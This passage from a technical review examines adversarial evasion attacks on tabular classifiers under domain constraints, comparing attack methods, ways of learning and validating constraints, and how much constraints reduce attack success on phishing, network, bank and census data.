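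C-PGD gives every rule the same fixed weight, which may be too small for one rule and too large for another. In October 2025, Nishad and colleagues addressed this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. For a rule broken by an amount $v$, it adds two terms to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\lambda v + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

After each step, the attack increases $\lambda$ by $\rho v$. At regular intervals, it also increases $\rho$ for every rule that is still broken. The penalty for a violation therefore keeps growing while the violation persists. For example, with $\lambda = 0$, $\rho = 1$ and $v = 2$, the penalty is 2. If the next step leaves $v$ unchanged, $\lambda$ rises to 2 and the penalty rises to 6. The attack treats misclassification as one more constraint with its own weights, and minimises the size of the perturbation.

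Nishad and colleagues compared this attack with MoEvA2 at two levels of computing effort. The table gives the feasible success rates in per cent, with the new attack first in each pair:

| Data | 300 steps, small MoEvA2 population | 625 steps, large MoEvA2 population |
|---|---|---|
| Loan requests | 45.2 / 19.4 | 56.6 / 69.4 |
| Network intrusions | 83.8 / 63.4 | 94.4 / 95.6 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 / 95.2 | 97.4 / 97.0 |
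| Water treatment | 91.2 / 89.0 | 90.4 / 90.0 |
| Water distribution | 25.6 / 3.8 | 28.8 / 28.0 |

The new attack did better than MoEvA2 on every dataset when MoEvA2 had few candidates to work with. With ten times as many, MoEvA2 matched the new attack on most datasets and did much better on loan requests, where the rules include several non-linear relations. But this took longer. On the intrusion data, each MoEvA2 step took 554 milliseconds, compared with 7.6 for the new attack.

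The same paper extends the method to universal perturbations, each of which is a single list of changes that an attacker computes once and adds to any input of a class, without seeing that input in advance. On unseen records, the constrained version succeeded more often than the best earlier method, which supports only linear constraints. Its success rate was 75.4% on medical-device traffic (against 35.1% for the earlier method), 58.3% on network intrusions (10.3%), 49.6% on water-treatment readings (10.7%), 12.2% on water-distribution readings (1.1%) and 2.9% on loan requests (0%). Computing the perturbation took 3 to 19 seconds, compared with several minutes for the earlier methods.

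Non-linear equations are a serious obstacle to universal perturbations, which may explain the poor result on loans. Adding (−400, 0, −40) to the flow record (2000, 10, 200) gives (1600, 10, 160), which is possible. The same change turns (2000, 20, 100) into (1600, 20, 60), which is impossible because the total should be 1200. A linear equation is easier to satisfy because a change that preserves it for one record preserves it for all.

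### Diffusion-based refinement and TCGE

In June 2025, Dogoulis and colleagues proposed CARDIFF, which repairs rows with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from corrupted data in many small steps, so it tends to move an unusual row towards rows like those in its training data. CARDIFF alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the row towards misclassification, and a few denoising steps, each followed by a small correction that brings the row closer to satisfying the rules.

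They tested CARDIFF on loan data with six relational constraints and measured the violation as the sum of the squared errors:

| Attack | Model accuracy under attack | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the model more often than PGD did, and its average violation was about an eighth of C-PGD's. But that average was still 1.8, so some rows, perhaps most, broke a rule. Dogoulis and colleagues did not report the share of feasible rows, so their results do not show how often attacks were both feasible and successful. The accuracy figures also appear to count infeasible rows as successful attacks, unlike those in the CAPGD experiments. CARDIFF needs differentiable rules, so an if–then rule would require a smooth approximation or a separate repair.

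*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee. It presents TCGE (tabular constraint guaranteed evasion), an add-on for existing attacks that applies the largest perturbation that breaks no constraint. TCGE covers linear and non-linear relations as well as correlated features. The researchers combined it with white-box and black-box attacks, the latter requiring no knowledge of the model's internals, in four constrained domains. They found that it added little running time and outperformed an attack designed for constrained tables.

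An algorithm can guarantee validity, because it can always fall back on the original record, but it cannot guarantee evasion for every input and budget. In the flow example, every possible record within the 10% budget still triggers the detector. Alhussien and colleagues nevertheless say that TCGE guarantees examples that are both valid and evasive. Shortening the step is also not enough to satisfy an equation. Lowering the total while raising the connections and the average breaks the flow rule however small the step is, so an attack that only shortened its steps would never leave the original record.

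### What each method guarantees and requires

The guarantees in the table apply only to the supplied rules, whether an expert wrote them or an algorithm learned them from data. The running times come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Rules it handles | What it guarantees | Access to the model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD | Structural | Structural rules hold | Gradients | Close to PGD |
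| C-PGD and CAPGD | Structural and relational | Relations may fail | Gradients | 1–9 seconds per test for CAPGD |
| FENCE | Any with a written update rule | Those rules hold | Gradients | One family or feature per step |
| Solver projection | Any the solver can express | All rules hold if it finds an answer | None for the repair itself | A bottleneck after a fast attack |
| MoEvA2 | Structural and relational | Relations may fail | Output scores | 48–165 seconds per test |
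| CAA | Structural and relational | Relations may fail | Gradients and output scores | 10–182 seconds per test |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Differentiable | Rules may fail | Gradients | 5–326 milliseconds per step |
| CARDIFF | Differentiable | Smaller violations, not zero | Gradients | PGD plus denoising steps |
| TCGE | Linear, non-linear and correlated | All rules hold, according to its designers | Depends on the attack it extends | Little added time |

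## Where do the constraints come from, and how can their quality be checked?

Structural constraints follow from the design of the features, so the hard part is obtaining and checking the relational ones. Real records that violate a rule can show that it is too strict. Finding a missing rule requires examples of impossible records, which ordinary datasets do not label.

Most researchers write the relational rules by hand. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 19 papers that enforce such rules explicitly. In 14 of them, the researchers took the rules from domain knowledge, and in the other five they extracted them automatically, using methods ranging from correlation analysis to logical rule mining. An expert can write down an equation such as $a = b \times c$ exactly, without any data.

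Experts also forget rules. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at companies that check customer records against hand-written rules. At the Austrian Post, a record that confuses the cities of Lienz and Linz can pass every check and cause a failed delivery. The same mistake recurs until someone adds a rule against it.

### Valiant's algorithm

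*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* uses a learning algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with candidate rules, which are logical statements called clauses, and deletes every rule that an observation breaks. It needs only valid records to learn from.

The paper's smallest example has two Boolean features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two observations. Both features are false in one observation and true in the other.

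| Candidate clause | What it forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | both false | deleted |
| $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | $x_1$ false, $x_2$ true | kept |
| not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false | kept |
| not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | both true | deleted |

The two remaining clauses together require the features to be equal. If a later record has $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false, the algorithm deletes the third clause as well. Further data can only loosen the rules, so a small sample tends to leave them too strict.

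For features with more than two values, a clause lists some values of each feature, and a record satisfies it if at least one feature has a listed value. For example, "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" forbids SSH over UDP.

### From memorising the data to the most permissive rules

A parameter $k$ sets how many values a clause may list for each feature. The paper shows its effect on a grid of 16 combinations, each pairing a letter from A to D with a number from 1 to 4. The four observed combinations are A4, B4, C4 and D1.

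| $k$ | Combinations accepted | Combinations rejected | Accepted without having been observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | D2, D3, D4 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | D4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | none |

With $k = 1$, the only clause left is "the letter is D or the number is 4". With $k = 3$, each clause forbids exactly one combination. The algorithm deletes the four clauses that forbid the observed combinations, and the remaining twelve forbid everything else. The algorithm has then memorised the data, so an attacker could use only records that already appear there. The paper proves that raising $k$ never makes an excluded combination acceptable.

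The experiments used $k = 1$, which is the worst case for the defender because it gives the attacker the most freedom. Ben-Tov and colleagues say it is also the only practical setting, because the number of candidate clauses grows exponentially at higher values of $k$. Even with $k = 1$, the number of candidates is the product of the number of values each feature can take. The researchers cut the network data from 41 features to 11 to keep the learning manageable, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

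Such permissive rules can miss simple relations. Suppose the data contain SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. If each clause lists one protocol and one service, there are six possible clauses, and these four observations violate all of them. The algorithm therefore learns no constraints and accepts NTP over TCP. Forbidding that combination requires a clause that lists two services.

The learned rules fit unseen data well. Rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the test records in the network data and 0.45% in the phishing data. For the network data, the algorithm learned 5,874 rules from the training records but only 5,330 from all the records. The test records therefore seem to have contradicted 544 rules that held in the training records.

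The researchers also built inputs that broke known network rules, to see whether the learned set would reject them. The set correctly required that a rejected connection carry no data, and that a packet with identical source and destination addresses receive no reply. But it also required that flows that failed during the TCP handshake with a certain service be spread across many destinations. This rule reflects how attackers behaved, because almost all of those flows came from attackers probing the network. No protocol requires this pattern, so an attacker who probed differently could probably send real traffic that the rule forbids.

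Rules can also go out of date. A new record can delete an obsolete clause, but it cannot restore one that an old record deleted. A deleted clause may need restoring if, for instance, a service stops supporting a protocol and a combination that used to occur becomes impossible. The paper suggests recording which observations led to each deletion, so that an expert who judges those observations outdated can restore the clause.

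### Denial constraints, hard and soft

Valiant's algorithm produces hard constraints, which must hold for every record in the data, so one faulty record can make it discard a correct rule. For example, in the phishing data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, about 0.1% of the pages break the rule that the shares of empty and external links add up to at most 100%. No real page can exceed 100%, so the cause is presumably rounding or a mistake in the feature extraction. An algorithm that looks for hard constraints would still have to discard the rule.

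A soft constraint may fail on a small share of the data. Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed each constraint a violation rate of up to 1%. They used FastADC, a database tool that searches for denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold together for a pair of rows $x$ and $x'$:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\; \neg\,(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_m)$$

Here $X$ is the set of rows, $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Each condition $p$, called a predicate, compares a feature of $x$ with a feature of $x'$ using $=$, $\neq$, $<$, $>$, $\le$ or $\ge$.

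The flow rule $a = b \times c$ implies one such constraint. If one flow has at least as many connections as another and at least as high an average, its total cannot be smaller:

$$\neg\,(b \ge b' \wedge c \ge c' \wedge a < a')$$

Comparing the record (1800, 11, 220) with the real record (2000, 10, 200) shows that the first is impossible, because it has more connections and a higher average but a smaller total. The record (2100, 11, 220) is also impossible, since its total should be 2,420, but comparing it with the same real record does not reveal this. Comparing it with (2200, 11, 200) would.

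### Why a fixed comparison record can only forbid boxes

Applying a denial constraint fully requires comparing the attacked row with every training row, which is too slow with thousands of constraints and tens of thousands of rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore rank the constraints and keep the best, favouring short ones with strong support in the data and few violations. For each of these, they keep only the comparison rows that fit it best. Their main experiments used one comparison row per constraint.

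Fixing the comparison row turns its values into constants. With (2000, 10, 200), the constraint above becomes

$$\neg\,(b \ge 10 \wedge c \ge 200 \wedge a < 2000)$$

Each condition now limits only one feature, so the forbidden records fill a box. A condition with $\neq$ cuts a slice out of the box. To make the mining faster, Ben-Tov and colleagues also restricted predicates to comparing the same feature across the two rows. No predicate can compare or add two features of the attacked row.

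Boxes can only approximate a rule such as $p + q \le 1$, where $p$ and $q$ are a page's shares of empty and external links. The impossible pairs form a triangle. A box that forbids $p > 0.5$ together with $q > 0.5$ covers half of it, and three boxes with corners at (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) cover three quarters. In general, $n$ boxes with corners evenly spaced along the line $p + q = 1$ cover $n/(n+1)$ of the triangle, so no finite number of them covers it completely.

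The uncovered part lies along the diagonal, where the rule is only slightly broken. With those three boxes, a page with 80% empty links and 22% external links passes, although its shares add up to 102%. Attacks with a small budget tend to cause such slight violations because they start from a real page and change it only a little.

FastADC may not find even these boxes. It keeps a constraint only if nearly all pairs of rows satisfy it, and "no page exceeds another in both shares" fails for many pairs of ordinary pages. FastADC would keep this constraint only if it included further predicates. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build real phishing pages from their results, they found that the mined set lacked subtle dependencies between the link shares.

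### Soundness and completeness

Let $X$ now stand for the set of all rows that are possible in the domain, and let $T$ be a set of constraints. $T$ is sound if every row that satisfies $T$ belongs to $X$. It is complete if every row in $X$ satisfies $T$.

An unsound set of constraints therefore lets a tester count impossible attacks, and an incomplete set makes the tester miss attacks that would work. A set can have both faults.

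Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A set with no rules is complete because it accepts everything, and a set that rejects everything is sound. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* describes Valiant's algorithm as sound, but that guarantee requires all the clauses up to the largest $k$, so it does not apply to the permissive rules with $k = 1$ that the experiments used.

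Nobody can list everything in $X$, so both properties have to be estimated. For completeness, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the share of unseen real rows that satisfy the constraints. For soundness they needed impossible rows, which they made by breaking rules that people had written by hand:

1. They took a test row that satisfied the mined constraints.
2. They picked one hand-written rule and changed a value in the row at random so that the row broke that rule.
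3. They checked whether the mined constraints now rejected the row.
4. They repeated this for every such row and every hand-written rule. The share of altered rows that the constraints rejected is the estimated soundness.

The main test used 1,500 rows from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records. One hand-written rule requires the outcome of an earlier campaign to be "unknown" for clients whom the bank did not contact in that campaign. Changing the outcome to "success" for such a client produces an impossible row, which a sound set of constraints would reject.

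| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, $k = 1$ | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness, which is high only when both are high. Almost every real client satisfied Valiant's 51,000 clauses, but so did 92.1% of the rows that broke a hand-written rule. This is unsurprising with $k = 1$, because a row satisfies a clause if any one of its 11 features has the listed value. A set of only 100 denial constraints did about as well as these clauses.

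The 5,000 denial constraints caught three quarters of the broken rows but rejected 11.7% of the real clients. Each constraint is allowed to fail on at most 1% of the training data, but different constraints reject different clients, so the rejections add up. A set of 3.5 million constraints (7,000 denial constraints with 500 comparison rows each) rejected 85.6% of real clients. The soundness test alters only rows that the set already accepts, so the set's perfect soundness was measured on only the remaining rows, about 216.

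Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the constraint set with the highest F1 score for their attacks. That score weights both kinds of error equally, but a defender who worries mainly about hidden attacks might prefer a more complete set. The choice of set also affects how often attacks appear to succeed.

### How far to trust the soundness figures

The soundness figures for the bank data depend on only four hand-written rules, which Ben-Tov and colleagues took from earlier work by Deutch and Frost:

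- If the bank had not contacted a client before, the earlier outcome is "unknown".
- The earlier outcome is "unknown" exactly when the bank had not contacted the client before.
- A student is single and at most 35 years old.
- A client who works in administration has a secondary education.

The second rule includes the first, so the list covers only three separate relationships. The last two rules do not hold for everyone. Married students exist, and 0.2% of the rows in the data break the student rule. A mined set that rejects married students scores higher on soundness in this test, even though such people are possible. The 75.1% therefore partly measures how well the constraints reproduce patterns in the sample. The test also cannot detect whether a mined set is missing a rule that is not on the list.

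The phishing data had no reference rules from earlier research, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five. One requires an address to contain fewer digits than characters. Another, $p + q \le 1$, prevents the shares of empty and external links from adding up to more than 100%. The set of about 5,000 denial constraints again had roughly the highest F1 score. But the test creates violations through random changes, and these can be easier to detect than the violations in a real attack. If 80% of a page's links are empty, any external share above 20% is forbidden. A random draw from the forbidden values averages 60%, which brings the total to 140%. A few boxes catch most violations that large, but a real attack may bring the total to only 102%.

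### Rules proposed by language models

Since 2025, researchers have used large language models to write rules, because a model can often infer from column names how the columns relate. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) first uses a model to describe the table's columns. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, then drafts rules one type at a time from a prompt that includes examples from the domain. The system splits wide tables into batches of columns to stay within the model's limits, so it could miss a rule that relates columns in different batches.

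A model's guess may be wrong, and the obvious check is to run it on the data. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, built this check into the search for rules:

1. A language model receives a description of the dataset, statistics for each column and 100 sample rows.
2. It proposes equations, linear inequalities or logical dependencies in a form that a program can run.
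3. An ordinary program tests each proposal on the whole table and accepts it if at most 0.5% of the relevant rows break it. A logical dependency must also apply to at least 0.5% of the table.
4. If a proposal fails, the model receives up to 20 rows that break it and may revise the rule up to three times.
5. The model repeats the search in three rounds for each kind of rule, and is told in later rounds which rules it has already tried.

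These rules avoid the problem with boxes. The model can write $p + q \le 1$ as a linear inequality and an equation such as $a = b \times c$ as a short piece of Python code. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with two language models. It detected violations in unseen test cases better than a single prompt without checks in all 18 comparisons of accuracy, precision and recall.

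Checking proposed rules against the table removes any that real rows contradict, which protects completeness, but it cannot detect missing rules. It also keeps rules that hold in the sample only by coincidence, as Valiant's algorithm does. Zhao and colleagues designed their method to repair synthetic data, not to test attacks, so their results do not show how an attacker would fare against the rules.

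Glock and colleagues' system, LeDQeR, instead looks for missing rules, starting from a faulty record that passed all the existing checks and caused a failure later. A language model proposes rules that would have caught the record, and four filters then remove rules that do not run, are incorrect, fail to generalise or duplicate others. The paper illustrates the need for these filters with an invented record whose street is "Unknown". A model might write a rule that requires every street to be "Unknown", which would accept the error and reject real addresses.

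On five datasets, the filtered rules worked on unseen data without flagging valid records. How well they caught errors depended on the error type and how much the prompt revealed about it. Most of the nine error types Glock and colleagues studied concern single values, but one covers contradictions, such as a postal code that does not match the city. A rule for catching that mismatch is harder to write as a simple lookup than it seems, because one Austrian postal code can cover nine municipalities and Vienna alone has 23 codes.

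The same procedure could extend the rules used to test attacks. An attack that exploits a missing rule produces the kind of record LeDQeR needs, an impossible row that satisfies every existing rule. Someone would still have to recognise that the row is impossible.

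## Do constraints make a model harder to fool?

Enforcing the rules of a domain cannot make a model easier to fool, because it only takes options away from the attacker. Experimental results vary widely on how much harder it makes the model to fool. Much of this variation comes from differences in the strength of the attacks and in how researchers count failed attacks. Permissive rules have stopped few strong attacks, while stricter rules have stopped many more but also forbid some inputs that are possible in reality.

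### The 2021 experiment on network and phishing data

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* tested whether constrained domains are naturally robust. Its network data came from NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a 1999 intrusion-detection dataset. This has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, covering normal traffic and four types of attack. The phishing data came from 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The models, which had no defences, correctly classified about 70% of the unmodified network records and more than 94% of the unmodified pages.

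The rules came from the most permissive form of Valiant's algorithm, which produced 1,995 rules for the phishing data. The researchers reasoned that if the models resisted an attacker with this much freedom, they would be even more robust under stricter rules.

The experiment compared PGD, which changes nearly every feature a little, with CSP, which changes one feature at each step. Both moved continuous features by 0.01 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, so after 35 steps a feature could have moved by about a third of its range. A solver then tried to repair each example that broke a rule.

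When PGD ran for more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of its examples broke the rules on the two datasets. Repairing PGD's examples raised the phishing model's accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. The paper concludes that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images.

### How the experiment counted failed repairs

The experiment counted an example as correctly classified if it still broke a rule after the repair, so a failed repair raised the reported accuracy as much as a correct answer from the model did.

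The solver could not repair about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, a larger share than the 34-point gain in accuracy. Failed repairs alone could therefore explain the whole gain if both figures come from attacks of similar length. Ben-Tov and colleagues list the 2021 results for PGD on the phishing data, with 60% of examples feasible and 60% both feasible and misclassified. If those figures are right, every repaired example fooled the model, and all the remaining accuracy came from examples the solver could not repair.

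Failed repairs explain only some of the attack's failures. When PGD took only a few steps, the solver repaired most of its examples, but the model then classified many of the repaired examples correctly. Different repairs of those examples might still have fooled the model.

The problem is clearer in the network results, where the model's reported accuracy rose when PGD ran for many steps, because the longer attack produced more examples that the solver could not repair. Running the attack for more steps cannot make the model harder to fool, so the rise must reflect a weakness of the attack and its repair.

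The argument that permissive rules give a cautious estimate of robustness has a similar gap. These rules give the attacker more freedom, but the estimate is cautious only if the attack uses that freedom well.

CSP provides better evidence, because the solver repaired nearly all of its examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues put CSP's feasible success rate on the phishing data at 60%. So even in the original experiment, most of CSP's attacks on the phishing model succeeded under the learned rules.

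### A stronger attack under the same kind of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA, which combines TabPGD, the freezing of unimportant features and a solver, on the same phishing data. They mined rules with the same permissive form of Valiant's algorithm, but they divided continuous values into ranges differently, so the rules were not identical to the earlier ones. They also trained their own network, which was 94.7% accurate on unaltered pages, and reimplemented the 2021 attacks because no public code existed.

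| Attack on the phishing model | Feasible success before repair | Feasible success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2021 result | not listed | 60.0% |
| CSP, 2021 result | not listed | 60.0% |
| PGD, new version of the 2021 attack | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| TabPGD | 54.7% | 82.5% |
| CaFA (TabPGD with feature freezing) | 77.7% | 87.6% |

The last four attacks targeted the same detector under the same kind of rules, yet their success rates after repair ranged from 32.4% to 87.6%. Someone who tried only the weakest attack would conclude that the model withstands two thirds of attempts, but it withstands only about one in eight from CaFA. The results were similar on the bank-marketing data, where CaFA succeeded on 87.8% of rows and PGD with the same solver on 26.9%, and on the census data, where the rates were 83.2% and 51.2%.

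These figures undermine the claim that the learned rules protect the model, but they do not show that 87.6% of real phishing pages could evade it. Valiant's rules accepted most of the impossible rows in the test on bank data, so CaFA's "feasible" successes may also include many inputs that cannot exist.

### Better rules, fewer successful attacks

The same paper also contains evidence that constraints matter. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA on the bank data with denial-constraint sets of different sizes and measured each set's quality by its F1 score. CaFA's feasible success rate was about 78% with a set that scored 13%, but about 30% with a set that scored 80%. The success rate also fell as the F1 score rose on the phishing data.

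CaFA's results under the two kinds of rules also differ widely:

| Data | Valiant's rules | 5,000 denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Census | 83.2% | 32.4% |

The rules may not explain the whole difference. Valiant's algorithm works with ranges of values, and Ben-Tov and colleagues note that working with the original values lets the solver enforce exact limits on each change. Repairs under Valiant's rules may therefore have had looser limits.

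On the bank data, each larger set of rules includes the smaller ones, so a perfect attack could not succeed more often under a larger set. The experiment estimates how much the added rules affect the success of one particular attack.

That estimate could be too large. The strict set also rejects some real bank clients, so some of the attacks it rules out may be possible. After repair, only 66.4% of CaFA's rows on the bank data satisfied the 5,000 constraints, and CaFA may also have missed feasible attacks on the other clients.

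Other features of the test make attacks look more successful than they are. The strict set still accepts some impossible rows. The test also counts any misclassified feasible row as a success, even if the network was already wrong about the original. The network misclassified 11% of clients before any attack. The figure of about 30% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve.

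### What the two results support together

CaFA succeeds often under Valiant's permissive rules, which an attacker who changes a few features slightly rarely breaks. It succeeds less often under stricter rules, which are closer to the real domain and make more of these small changes infeasible. The results support the claim that accurate constraints can considerably reduce the success of a strong attack, but they don't show that a constrained domain is safe, since a good attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of bank clients and more than half of phishing pages.

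The choice of attack still matters under strict rules. Under the 5,000 denial constraints on the phishing data, CaFA had a feasible success rate of 58.5%, MoEvA2 43.5% and C-PGD 3.4%. C-PGD fooled the network on 99.4% of the pages, but almost none of the rows it produced were feasible. A team that used only C-PGD could easily mistake this low success rate for natural robustness in the network.

An attack's success also depends on the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA with denial constraints against a second network, TabNet. The attack's success rate against TabNet was 44.1% on phishing pages and 17.6% on bank clients, both lower than against the standard network, but its 43.7% on census records was higher. The constraints limit which inputs can reach a model, but how it classifies them still depends on its design and training.

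### Adding constraints as a defence

If natural constraints make attacks harder, a defender could try to create more of them. Simonetto and colleagues tested this by adding features computed from pairs of existing ones. Each new feature $f_e$ is 1 if exactly one of the two original values is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise:

$$f_e(x) = (\bar{f}_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\bar{f}_2 \le x_2)$$

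Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two values, $\bar{f}_1$ and $\bar{f}_2$ are their averages, and $\oplus$ means "exclusive or". The new constraint requires $f_e$ to match this formula after every change.

Suppose the flows in a training set average 1,700 bytes and 12 connections. The flow record (2000, 10, 200) is above average in bytes and below average in connections, so its new feature is 1. If the bot sends (1600, 10, 160) instead, both values are below average and the feature becomes 0. An attack that lowers the bytes to 1,600 but leaves the new feature at 1 produces an infeasible record.

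Simonetto and colleagues built these features from pairs of the most important features that an attacker could change. They kept the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of original features. For the botnet data, which has 756 features, this limit allows 171 pairs drawn from 19 features. They then retrained the models with the added features and found that performance on unaltered data stayed similar.

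| Model and data | Attack | Success without added constraints | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loan requests | C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
| Neural network, loan requests | MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 80.43% |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest, loan requests | MoEvA2 | 41.51% | 19.73% |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 5.41% | 6.63% |
| Random forest, Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 39.30% | 28.52% |
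| Random forest, web addresses | MoEvA2 | 31.89% | 20.99% |

The defence stopped MoEvA2 completely on one network, had a moderate effect in most other cases and did not help the botnet random forest. Combining the defence with retraining on feasible adversarial examples reduced MoEvA2's success rate to 0.77% on the loan random forest but left it at about 77% on the loan neural network.

These tests assume that the attacker knows the added features and constraints, so the defence does not rely on secrecy. But MoEvA2 does not make full use of this knowledge. It treats each new feature as another value to search for and penalises values that do not match the formula. An attacker who knows the formula could instead search over the original features and calculate the new ones after every change, so the new constraints would always hold.

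An attacker who edits a real object doesn't need the formula, because the detector's own software calculates the new features. The bot can still send the traffic described by (1600, 10, 160), and the monitor will set the extra feature to 0. The added constraints therefore don't rule out any traffic the bot could send before.

The defence could still work by changing the model. Retraining it with the new features may make evasion harder, and sudden jumps in its score can misdirect a gradient-based attack. But an attacker can avoid these jumps by keeping each value on the same side of its average, which leaves the new features unchanged.

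The perturbation budget could also make the defence look stronger than it is. On features scaled from 0 to 1, switching one binary feature gives an L2 distance of at least 1. If the budget includes the added features, it may rule out a change that a real attacker could make with no effort.

Some evidence suggests that the defence slows the search more than it prevents evasion. MoEvA2 needed about ten times as many generations to reach the same success rate against the defended loan networks. The 0% success rate on the defended botnet network may also depend on the length or design of the search, since longer runs of MoEvA2 later defeated two networks that had seemed robust on the same data. A version of MoEvA2 that recalculates the added features would be a fairer test.

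Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest a variation on the defence, in which the new features are arithmetic functions too complicated for denial constraints to express. An attacker who mines such constraints from data could not learn these functions. This would hinder CaFA, but not an attacker who edits real objects and lets the detector calculate the features.

### Tabular foundation models

Constrained attacks are still relevant to more recent models. In June 2025, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. Both models classify new rows with the help of labelled examples, called the context. Djilani and colleagues enforced rules between features, which Nassiri and colleagues did not do when they later attacked the same type of model.

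They used CAA, the combination of CAPGD and MoEvA2. The attacker knew the model's parameters and its context, and had a distance budget of 0.5. The team used three datasets:

- loan requests, with 28 features and 9 non-linear constraints
- web addresses, with 63 features and 14 constraints
- intensive-care patients, with 186 features and 31 linear constraints.

On loan requests, CAA reduced robust accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL. These figures cover only rows in the positive class, which the attacker wants the model to mislabel. The most robust specialised model, a neural network called STG, kept 52.6% accuracy under the same attack. Another specialised network, RLN, had failed completely against CAA in 2024. When attacks must obey domain constraints, robustness can therefore range from moderate to none, depending on the model.

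Djilani and colleagues also used the foundation models to attack other models. An attacker who cannot inspect a target can alter rows to fool TabPFNv2 or TabICL and then submit them to the target. These rows often fooled random forests and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, but were less effective against neural networks designed for tables. Foundation models are convenient substitutes for the target because they need little training data.

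As a defence, the team gradually replaced rows in the context with adversarial versions, without changing the model's parameters. On loan requests, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. That is still below the 52.6% of the undefended STG network and the 81.5% that STG reached after training on adversarial examples.

The tests omit the botnet data, where constraints have appeared to protect models most. Each row of that data has 756 features, and the foundation models accept at most 500. It is therefore unclear how foundation models would fare on data with hundreds of relational constraints.

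### Kernel machines

In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* applied CaFA to classifiers that label a new row by comparing it with the training rows, using a similarity function called a kernel. The study tested kernel ridge regression, whose kernel is fixed, and recursive feature machines, which learn how much weight the kernel gives each feature. It compared both with an ordinary neural network.

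The budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075 are fractions of each ordered feature's range. The table shows accuracy after the solver's repairs, counting only feasible rows:

| Data | Model | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Neural network | 94.8% | 42.0% | 38.1% | 31.5% |
| Phishing | Kernel ridge regression | 92.6% | 31.1% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| Phishing | Recursive feature machine | 95.2% | 63.5% | 56.4% | 41.8% |
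| Bank marketing | Neural network | 87.8% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 64.6% |
| Bank marketing | Kernel ridge regression | 89.7% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Bank marketing | Recursive feature machine | 89.7% | 75.0% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Census | Neural network | 84.3% | 64.2% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Census | Kernel ridge regression | 72.4% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| Census | Recursive feature machine | 80.8% | 38.0% | 33.7% | 30.4% |

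The paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data but less robust on the census data. Results also varied by type of kernel machine. On the phishing data, the recursive feature machine did best at every budget, while kernel ridge regression did worse than the neural network at the two smaller budgets. On the bank data, kernel ridge regression did best at every budget.

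Its accuracy of about 86% on bank data at every budget does not establish that it is nearly immune to the attack, because the table leaves out every row that remained infeasible. The set of feasible rows can change with the model and the budget, which makes accuracies hard to compare. On phishing data, for example, the accuracy of kernel ridge regression rose from 31.1% to 36.8% when the budget tripled. Before repair, the neural network's accuracy on feasible bank rows was 90.3% at the smallest budget, higher than its accuracy without any attack, presumably because the rows that were feasible after the attack were easier than average to classify.

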